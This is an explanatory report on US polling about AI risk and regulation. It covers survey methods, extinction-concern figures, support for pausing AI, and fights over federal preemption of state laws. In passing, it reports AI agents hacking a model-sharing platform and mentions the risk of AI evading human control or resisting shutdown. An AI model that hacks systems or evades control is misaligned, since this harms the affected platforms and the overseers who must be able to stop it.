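# US public opinion polling on AI risk and regulation

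## Who polls Americans about AI, and how do the polls work?

US opinion polls on artificial intelligence (AI) measure how Americans feel about the technology, what dangers they expect from it, and what they want their governments to do about it. Pollsters asked these questions only occasionally before 2023 but have asked them regularly since, as chatbots such as ChatGPT became widely used and Congress, the White House and the states began to argue over rules for the companies that build AI.

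Polls largely agree that about half of adults are more concerned than excited about AI, and about one in ten are more excited than concerned. Results on specific questions vary more. In early April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 64% of adult citizens expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) put the share of adults at 79% in May, and Pew Research Center (2026) put it at 71% in June. Gaps like these mostly come from differences in who answers a poll and exactly what the pollster asks.

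### The five pollsters

Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan research organisation that takes no policy positions. Its parent, The Pew Charitable Trusts, is its main funder. Pew polls adults through a probability panel, a standing group of respondents recruited by random sampling. It draws home addresses from the Postal Service's list, writes to each household with a payment enclosed and invites the adult with the next birthday. People cannot join without an invitation. The main weakness is that few people complete every stage of the process. For a February 2026 survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of the panel members Pew approached took part. But only 12% of the people Pew first tried to recruit had answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited had joined the panel, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying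 these four figures gives a response rate of 3%.

Gallup, a polling company, keeps a panel of roughly 100,000 people recruited by dialling random telephone numbers or sampling addresses. It often polls on AI with a partner. One is Bentley University in Massachusetts. According to Bentley-Gallup (2025), their annual survey on business and society began in 2022, and its trend data on AI go back to 2023. Another is the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that makes policy recommendations on AI and national competitiveness.

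Quinnipiac University (2026) still polls by telephone, with live interviewers who call random landline and mobile numbers and speak English or Spanish, as the respondent prefers. The university pays the full cost of its polls, and the polling unit is part of its marketing and communications office. YouGov, a commercial firm, uses an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys, and selects a sample of them that resembles the country's adult citizens.

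The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which Daniel Colson founded in 2023, is the only one of the five that itself takes part in the policy debate. It polls likely voters, whom it finds on opt-in web panels through Cint, a marketplace for survey respondents. AIPI describes itself as an independent research organisation. Colson also runs the AI Policy Network, which lobbies. In an appeal to donors, AIPI says its mission is to "channel public concern into effective governance" and that much of its focus is on the risk of humanity losing control of advanced AI. It takes its poll results to senior policymakers in both parties. Over twelve months it received about $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, and from individual donors. AIPI has a goal and chooses its own questions, but it publishes their full wording, so anyone can check what respondents read.

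### Weighting and the margin of error

No sample matches the US population exactly without adjustment. Pollsters therefore weight their results, counting some respondents more than others until the sample reflects the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. If people without a degree make up 60% of adults but 40% of a sample, each respondent without a degree counts as one and a half people. In YouGov's April survey, the weights ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, so one respondent could count nearly a hundred times as much as another.

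The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would move a result 95 times in 100. For a result near 50% in a simple random sample of n people, it is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or 0.98/√n. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a margin of ±4.2 points for the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±3.1 points. The survey is only as precise as a simple random sample of about 545 people, which is (0.98/0.042)².

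Uneven weights are the usual reason for such a loss, since a sample in which a few people count for a lot behaves like a smaller one. YouGov publishes enough detail to follow the arithmetic. Its weights average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.809. A common approximation multiplies the simple margin by √(1 + 0.809²), or 1.29. For 1,099 respondents the simple margin is ±2.96, and 2.96 × 1.29 gives 3.8, which is the margin YouGov reports. The same conversion for all five pollsters shows how little the headline count of respondents reveals:

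| Survey | Respondents | Reported margin | Equivalent simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | ±1.8 | about 2,960 |
| Bentley-Gallup, May 2025 | 3,007 adults | ±2.8 | about 1,225 |
| Quinnipiac University, May 2026 | 1,316 adults | ±3.4 | about 830 |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | ±3.8 | about 665 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | ±4.2 | about 545 |

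Margins of error are larger for subgroups than for the full sample. AIPI's June survey included about 339 Republicans. If weighting reduces precision as much among them as in the full sample, a result for Republicans alone has a margin of about ±7 points.

The margin-of-error formula also assumes that people were selected at random, which is a problem for YouGov and AIPI polls because they use opt-in panels. People choose whether to join these panels, so, as Gallup points out, nobody knows the probability that any given person would end up in the sample. The margin for such a poll is best read as what the error would be if weighting had removed every difference between the panel and the public except those due to chance.

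### What the margin leaves out

Some people who take surveys for money click through without reading. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) estimates how many, using a November 2024 Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents. The survey included four questions that almost everyone should truthfully have answered no. Six per cent claimed to use Fizzypress, a social network Pew had invented, and 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. In all, 18% failed at least one of the four questions. Seven per cent answered yes to ten or more of 15 ordinary yes/no questions, compared with only 1% to 2% of people in random panels who were asked a similar set in 2023.

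These results are directly relevant to AIPI's polls because Mercer's respondents came from Lucid, a marketplace that Cint bought in 2021, and AIPI finds its respondents through the Cint Exchange, which combines Lucid's tools with Cint's own. The exchange runs its own fraud checks, and AIPI gives less weight to people who fail its attention checks. Such screening helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. When Mercer removed everyone who had failed a trap question, the share of habitual yes-sayers fell from 7% to 1%, and the average boost an answer got from being listed first fell from 7 points to 3.

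False respondents who agree with everything distort the results for rare opinions more than for common ones. If they make up 7% of a sample, a view that 80% of the honest respondents hold comes out at 81%, but a view that 5% hold comes out at 12%. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's head of survey methods, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) that opt-in polls may match random ones on the opinion of all adults, but go wrong on rare behaviours and on young people. False respondents often claim to be young. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* recounts how a YouGov poll for *The Economist* suggested that a substantial share of young Americans denied the Holocaust, while Pew's random panel found very few who did.

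AIPI's figures by age may have the same flaw. In its June 2026 survey, concern about AI rose from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those 65 and over, the widest demographic split in the study. In the same month, Pew found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, compared with 59% of those 65 and over. In Gallup's panel, adults under 30 were more negative than the country as a whole. These results give reason to distrust AIPI's age gradient, because Pew and Gallup use random panels and AIPI uses an opt-in sample, though differences in question and population could explain part of the discrepancy. AIPI cites a 2023 check of its method, in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar answers. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the check could not reveal an error that both panels share.

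Even attentive respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, 1981) describes an experiment in which about 60% of one random part of the sample agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. Nearly as many in another random part agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. A forced choice between the two positions avoids the problem. AIPI uses both formats, and the three agree/disagree items in its June survey, which include no counterargument, drew higher support than any of its forced choices.

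Whether a pollster offers "not sure" as an answer also affects the results, and partly explains why the polls differ on jobs. YouGov offered it, and 18% chose it. Of those who gave a definite answer, 78% expected fewer jobs, almost exactly Gallup's figure. Counting only definite answers raises Pew's figure from 71% to 83%. The time spans also differed, with Gallup asking about the next ten years, Pew about the next 20, and YouGov setting no limit. On the less familiar question of whether Washington should block state AI laws, 30% of YouGov's respondents were not sure. A poll without that option would have spread those people over the other answers.

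Earlier questions in a poll can change how people answer later ones. Schuman and Presser also repeated a Cold War experiment on whether the United States should admit communist reporters. 55% said yes when that question came first, and 75% did when it followed one about American reporters in communist countries. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the question on excitement and concern is number 24, after 13 others on AI, most of which describe its dangers or possible rules for it. AIPI found 56% concerned and 18% excited. The order may have raised the figure for concern, but measuring by how much would require asking a random half of the sample that question first.

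Finally, people will give opinions on issues they had not thought about before being asked. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the Ohioans they asked took a position on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. The same can happen in polls on AI policy. In February 2026, 48% of adults told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI, and probably far fewer had followed particular bills. Many of AIPI's questions explain a proposal and then give an argument on each side. The answers are useful evidence of how voters react to a short briefing, but weaker evidence of what they already thought.

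### Two trends

Many of these errors matter less when measuring change over time. If a question's wording raises the result by five points every year, subtracting one year's result from another's removes the error. This works only if the pollster keeps the question and the method the same.

Pew has the longest useful series. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and it rotates the order of the first two answers. Bentley-Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each.

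| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | More harm than good (Bentley-Gallup to 2025; Gallup for 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% (November) | – |
| 2022 | 38% (December) | – |
| 2023 | 52% (August) | 40% (May) |
| 2024 | 51% (August) | 31% (May) |
| 2025 | 50% (June) | 31% (May) |
| 2026 | 52% (June) | 39% (May) |

Pew's 2021 question was worded slightly differently, with a sentence explaining what AI programs do, so the wording is constant only from December 2022. Nearly all the change came in the next eight months. Concern rose by 14 points, mostly drawn from people who had felt equally concerned and excited, whose share fell from 46% to 36%. Concern has been flat since then. The rise from 50% to 52% in the latest year is too small to be meaningful by itself, because the margin of error on the difference between two surveys with margins of ±1.8 points each is √(1.8²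 + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points.

The Bentley-Gallup series started in May 2023, so it may have missed much of the jump that Pew recorded. Its results later shifted during a period when Pew's did not. Gallup describes two years of improving attitudes that ended in 2026, but on the harm question all the improvement came in the first year. The share answering "more harm than good" rose eight points between 2025 and 2026, well beyond sampling error. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly did improve twice, from 21% in 2023 to 23% and then 31%, before slipping to 27% in 2026.

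Pew's and Gallup's results can differ without either being wrong, because they ask different questions. Pew asks how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life, while Gallup asks them to judge AI's effects. Gallup's middle answer is also more popular. In 2026, 52% chose "equal amounts" in Gallup's survey, compared with 37% who felt equally concerned and excited in Pew's. Someone who finds a chatbot useful but dislikes where AI is heading could move to Gallup's middle answer and still tell Pew they are concerned. That would fit the 2024 figures, though neither survey tests this explanation.

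Both series show young adults becoming more negative about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows concern among under-30s rising from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. In Gallup's polls, the share of under-30s who see more harm than good rose from 30% to 47%. The rise doesn't show in Pew's flat total because concern among Americans aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47% over the same three years.

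## How many Americans fear that AI could end humanity, and do they want it slowed or stopped?

Since April 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first poll, of 20,810 adults, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). Three years later, the figure was 45%.

| YouGov survey | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
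|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern fell at some point after 2023 and then rose again. YouGov (2025) reported a rise from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. With about 1,100 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly six points, so that rise is barely larger than chance could explain. The eight-point rise from March 2025 to spring 2026 is less likely to be due to chance.

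The overall totals were similar in 2023 and 2026, but the results by age changed greatly. In its second survey of April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, twice the 30% among those 65 and over. In spring 2026 the figures were 43% and 44%. Margins for groups of this size are roughly ±8 points, far too small to explain the change. False respondents may account for some of the 2023 gap, but 30 points is too large for them to explain all of it. Young people in that survey were also much more worried than older ones about asteroids and an alien invasion, but no more worried about nuclear weapons, which is the pattern false respondents would produce.

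People who worry about AI tend to worry more about other harms than about extinction. In a spring 2026 YouGov poll, 18% were very concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. For the 15 other possible harms in the poll, that share ranged from 37% for the reinforcement of social biases to 63% for misleading deepfakes.

### Why Quinnipiac found 73%

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is 28 points above YouGov's figure from the spring.

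Part of the gap comes from the answer options. YouGov let people say they were not sure, and 18% did, while only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Excluding those people raises YouGov's figure to 54% and Quinnipiac's to 74%, which leaves about 20 points unexplained. Even if every unsure person in YouGov's survey had said they were concerned, its total would have reached only 63%.

The remaining difference between the two polls is mostly in how strongly people are concerned. Among people who gave a definite answer, 39% in Quinnipiac's poll and 22% in YouGov's were very concerned, while 36% and 33% were somewhat concerned.

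Quinnipiac's wording is easier to agree with, because AI could threaten human survival without ending it and because the question says "potentially." It also leaves more room for harm that people do with AI. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can easily agree that AI potentially threatens human survival, but may hesitate over a question in which AI itself causes the end of the human race. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it.

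YouGov tested changes to its question in 2023. In the first survey, the extinction question followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence and one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second, neither question came before the extinction question, YouGov also asked about eight other causes of extinction, and people could first say that extinction by AI was impossible. Concern stayed at 46%, which is good evidence that the figure doesn't depend on these changes. But both versions kept the phrase about the end of the human race, so the test can't show how much a milder phrase would raise the figure.

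News events could also explain the difference between the two 2026 polls. Between them, AI agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that a researcher then left the AI company Anthropic in September and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to cooperate on slowing down. These events may well have raised fears of extinction. But Quinnipiac's broader measure hardly changed between March and September, when 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. YouGov's results on extinction in the table differ by at most nine points over three years, so a 20-point jump in six months would be unusual.

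Quinnipiac's use of live telephone interviewers could also matter, because people may find it harder to tell an interviewer that human survival doesn't concern them than to click on that answer. But online polls have also produced high figures. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a web poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico on September 13–15. Of 2,064 adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That poll used a different answer scale, so its figure isn't directly comparable with either of the others.

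The softer wording probably accounts for the largest part of the remaining gap, and the news and telephone interviewing for some of the rest. To measure each part, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different one of the two questions.

### Being concerned and thinking it likely

A common objection to asking people how "concerned" they are is that their answers mix how likely they think something is with how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned about it, while someone who thinks it is certain but a million years away might not be concerned at all.

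YouGov's second 2023 survey asked people how likely various causes were to wipe out humanity and how concerned they were about each. For AI the two figures were close, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned. The gap was wider for some other causes. For example, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

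The same survey shows where AI stood among nine possible causes of extinction:

| Cause | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

A quarter of people say they are concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity (bottom row), so some of the 46% for AI probably reflects a readiness to worry about any catastrophe a pollster names. Naming a cause seems to raise concern. Before mentioning any of the nine causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned, 23 points fewer than for nuclear weapons alone. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to rate a specific event as more likely than a general one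 that includes it.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a lower figure from a more recent poll. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. YouGov's 44% includes everyone who chose "somewhat likely" and covers all adult citizens, so the difference doesn't show that belief has fallen since 2023. Nearly all of the 27% left AI out of their top two issues, so they don't seem to act on the belief politically.

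Politico's poll measured how large a risk people see, which falls between measuring belief and measuring concern. Seventeen per cent called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. The top two answers total 37%, and adding the third gives the 63% that news reports rounded up to two-thirds. That larger figure is hard to interpret because a moderate risk could mean a 5% chance to one person and a 50% chance to another. Landymore's headline that most Americans are "terrified" goes well beyond these results, since people can see a moderate risk without worrying much about it.

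About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought they say so to make their products seem more powerful or important.

### Too fast, but how much slower?

Most Americans think AI is moving too quickly. The AP-NORC Center, a research centre run by The Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults through a probability panel on September 24–28, 2026. It found that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

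The view that AI is moving too fast seems to predate September's news. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, from early 2026, about 60% of registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, 30% said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow. Fox asked about the use of AI and AP-NORC asked about its development, but the results are very close.

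Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want anything from a little more caution to a complete halt. At the cautious end, agreement is easy to find. In a Fox News poll from late 2025, 80% of voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 20% preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Support for a halt depends much more on the question:

| Poll | The halt | The alternative | Share choosing the halt |
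|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 3, 2023 | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | Oppose the pause | 69% |
| YouGov, April 7–11, 2023 | The same pause, in three wordings | Oppose the pause | 57% to 61% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause, because AI is "good enough" | Continue, because advanced AI could bring large benefits | 48% |
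| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Slow down, or one of two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The 69% result came a few days after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for the pause. YouGov's question described the letter and the signers' fears but gave no opposing arguments. A week later, to test whether this had skewed the result, YouGov gave each respondent one of three versions at random. Support for a pause was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the original wording and 60% when critics' arguments followed the signers'.

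YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but the test was too small to establish that. About 333 people saw each version, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 7.5 points between two versions, even before allowing for weighting. The test could easily have missed an effect of five points. The original wording also drew 69% in one survey and 61% in the next. The first survey was closer in time to the letter, and its pause question followed one about AI becoming more intelligent than people. Either could have added a few points to the first result.

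By September 2026, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported slowing AI development, while President Trump opposed it because he feared that China would gain an advantage. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Fifty-eight per cent of Harris voters favoured a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options later that month. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop until safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

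The extra options probably explain much of the difference between 48% and 30%. People who wanted AI companies to slow down had to pick one of the extremes in Politico's poll. If everyone who wanted to stop would also have chosen Politico's pause, its 48% support would correspond to that 30% plus about 18 of the 47 points for slowing down. This estimate is rough because the two polls used different methods and described the halt differently. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on another September poll, also reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

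Polling by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) shows most clearly that support for a halt depends on the alternative. AIPI asked likely voters about the same proposal twice, a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation but lost by 21% to 66% against mandatory safety standards. At least 42% of likely voters (63% minus 21%) would therefore take a ban over no rules but would not choose it over standards. AIPI itself writes that the support for a ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative".

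That interpretation fits the numbers, but AIPI made the standards sound very attractive. They included guardrails to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons and to prevent AI from evading human control. A voter who believed this description could expect the main benefit of a ban while keeping the benefits of better AI. Much of the disagreement among experts is about whether any standard could deliver that. In AIPI's summary of the debate, even supporters of regulation call human control of AI an unsolved problem. Some of the 66% might have chosen the ban if they had read that the standards could fail.

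AIPI also asked about AI smarter than humans, often called superintelligence, and 82% agreed that companies should not build it until they can demonstrate control over it, while 8% disagreed. That proposal sounds much like the ban that only 21% preferred to standards. One reason for the gap is the agree/disagree format. Another is that the ban would stop the next model, since it covers anything more powerful than today's systems, while the superintelligence rule would restrict a product that few people think exists yet. In YouGov's spring survey, only 10% of adults thought AI was already more intelligent than people, while 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to become so eventually.

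Public support for a pause depends on the alternative. The relevant AIPI figure is 63% if Congress would otherwise do nothing, but 21% if it could pass binding standards that voters trust. Quinnipiac's 30% applies when slowing down is also an option. An advocate who quotes 63% and an opponent who quotes 21% can both be describing the same voters accurately.

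## What rules do Americans want, and should Washington override the states?

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 48% wanted much more regulation of AI, 27% somewhat more, 9% no change and 4% less. In March, 74% said in a Quinnipiac University poll that the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% in April 2025.

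The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of a probability panel. The share who thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI was 65% in February and March and 68% in June and July, and about 8% said "too much" both times. Chance alone could explain the small rise. The surveys were able to detect a real shift in opinion, since 1,241 people took both and opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same months.

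Support for AI rules goes beyond support for regulation in general. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of likely voters for the advocacy group Demand Progress, 68% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 21% that it would regulate AI too much. For business in general, 44% worried more about too little regulation and 45% about too much.

### Rules from a government they distrust

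Most Americans also doubt that the government can regulate AI well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Fox News put the figure at 63% of registered voters in early 2026, little changed since 2023. If 75% of adults want more regulation and 67% lack confidence in the government to regulate AI, at least 42% (75 + 67 − 100) hold both views.

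These views are compatible, because someone who expects Congress to do nothing about AI has no confidence in the government as a regulator and wants more rules for the same reason.

Most Americans don't trust AI companies either. In September 2026, 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pew's respondents were about as doubtful of companies as of the government, and about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. But when the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between the two in June 2026, 62% preferred safety standards that the government sets and checks, and 24% preferred standards that companies set and check themselves. In the same month, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) found that voters considered Big Tech a greater threat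 to the country than big government.

More Americans want independent experts to test AI systems than want the government or the companies to do it. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that in a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while only 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% the companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet "independent safety standards" even if that slows development, and 9% were opposed. Support may be this high partly because the standards are described as independent, so people can support them without having to trust either the government or the industry.

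### Which rules have support

AIPI tested more proposals than any of the other pollsters. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and required government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The Miami Herald notes that on June 2, eight days before the survey began, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their models for review voluntarily.

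Several narrower measures also had majority support after respondents read arguments on both sides. Support was 70% for cybersecurity requirements on AI developers, 69% for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and 64% for giving the federal office that tests AI models a permanent basis in law. Working with other countries on shared safety standards was less popular, at 55% to 26%. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters favored coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and 49% favored acting independently.

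The highest figure in the AI Policy Institute's survey is the 86% who agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". People tend to agree with agree/disagree items, and this one mentioned no drawbacks and didn't define the switch. As the institute points out, it could mean cutting power to a data centre, withdrawing access to a model or controlling the chips it runs on, and researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an open problem. The result is good evidence that people want humans to be able to stop AI, but it doesn't show much about which law they would accept to make that possible.

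### Do one-sided questions inflate the support?

An obvious objection to these results is that few people will choose "no regulation" over rules that stop terrorists from building bioweapons. AIPI says it mostly paired each option with its strongest objection, but its 78% question includes no argument against the standards. Most of its other questions do present both sides, so they partly test this objection. The table lists AIPI's eight questions on federal oversight in the order they appeared.

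| Question number and proposal | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative | Arguments from both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11. Government tests for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Yes |
| 12. Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | Yes |
| 13. Required rather than voluntary review | 65% | 22% | No |
| 14. Focus on safety review rather than AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | Yes |
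| 15. Formal review, as for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Yes |
| 16. Government-led rather than company-led standards | 62% | 24% | Yes |
| 26. Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 78% | 8% | No |
| 31. Required safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Yes |

When respondents saw both sides, support ranged from 59% to 71%, still a majority. The 78% figure is therefore probably noticeably higher than a balanced question would find. AIPI itself writes that the "size of the oversight majority depends on the question".

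The order of the questions may also matter. The lowest figure came from the survey's first question about AI, and the two highest came near the end, after respondents had read a lot about possible dangers. The proposals also differ, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from question order, wording or the policy itself. The 59% is the best choice for a single cautious number, though even that question mentions bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

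*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, tested support more strictly. The programme gave 1,202 adults a briefing on each proposal and then the best arguments for and against it, which experts from both sides had reviewed. The proposals concerned AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and health care. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, but 77% to 84% found the supporting arguments convincing. In the end, 79% favoured making such programs pass a government test before use, 78% government audits of those already in use, and 74% making companies disclose their training data to the government on request.

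This is strong evidence that support doesn't depend on hiding the other side's case. But the programme used opt-in panels, including Cint's, so it may share some of AIPI's sampling errors. Testing hiring software for bias is also a different proposal from reviewing the safety of the most powerful models, so the 79% figure doesn't directly apply to safety reviews.

Neither survey tested whether people would accept regulation with a drawback they would feel themselves. Pollsters usually present slower development as the downside of regulation. In the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted to develop it as fast as possible. But most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so for them a slowdown is a benefit. The Gallup question didn't mention falling behind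 other countries, which would be a more serious drawback, since 79% in the same survey said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than others.

### The fight over state laws

Several states have passed their own AI laws, but AI companies would mostly prefer one set of national rules. Preemption is the legal term for a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules.

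In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. A later version let states regulate if they gave up certain federal funds for broadband and AI (Toscano and Bailey 2025, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*). The Senate struck the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise showed interest in putting preemption into the annual defence bill (Institute for Family Studies, *Poll*), but that attempt also failed. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing two of his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress (Toscano and Stone 2026, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*).

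Later proposals combined preemption with federal safety rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have required large developers to address catastrophic risks and barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

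*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from the same month that would also have overridden state AI laws. But by December 4 the three main bills on advanced AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, all left stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". None of the three bills had become law.

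### Why support for preemption ranges from 16% to 71%

Groups with a stake in preemption paid for many of the polls on it. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) comes from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that led a coalition against the ten-year ban. The Institute for Family Studies had also warned publicly against preemption. Morning Consult conducted the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) for TechNet, a technology-industry group on the other side. YouGov (2025) ran its own poll on preemption and repeated the question in spring 2026.

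| Poll | What the question proposed | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on state rules, in the budget bill | – | 59% | – |
| Toscano and Bailey, June 2025 | Congress blocks states from regulating AI for ten years | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Congress blocks states through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |
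| TechNet, November 2025 | One national AI development policy rather than 50 state ones | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | States should not be allowed to make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| YouGov, November 2025 | Federal government blocks states from passing their own AI laws | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | The same | 31% | 40% | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | States should not be allowed to regulate AI | 16% | 70%, in two options | 14% |

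The four November polls are the most useful to compare because three of them ran within five days of each other, so news can hardly explain the differences. Support for the national side ranged from 19% to 71%. Excluding people who were unsure narrows the range only slightly, to between 25% and 71%.

The Institute for Family Studies' 19% and YouGov's 34% both came from YouGov's panel. Wording explains the gap better than the difference in who was polled. YouGov's question didn't mention a particular bill or time limit, whereas the institute asked about an AI measure inside a military bill, which gave people something else to dislike. The institute's June question mentioned a ten-year ban instead of a military bill, and the result was nearly the same. The institute polled voters while YouGov polled all adults, but that difference can't account for the gap. If 60% of adults had voted and 19%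 of those voters supported preemption, about 57% of non-voters would have had to support it to produce YouGov's 34%.

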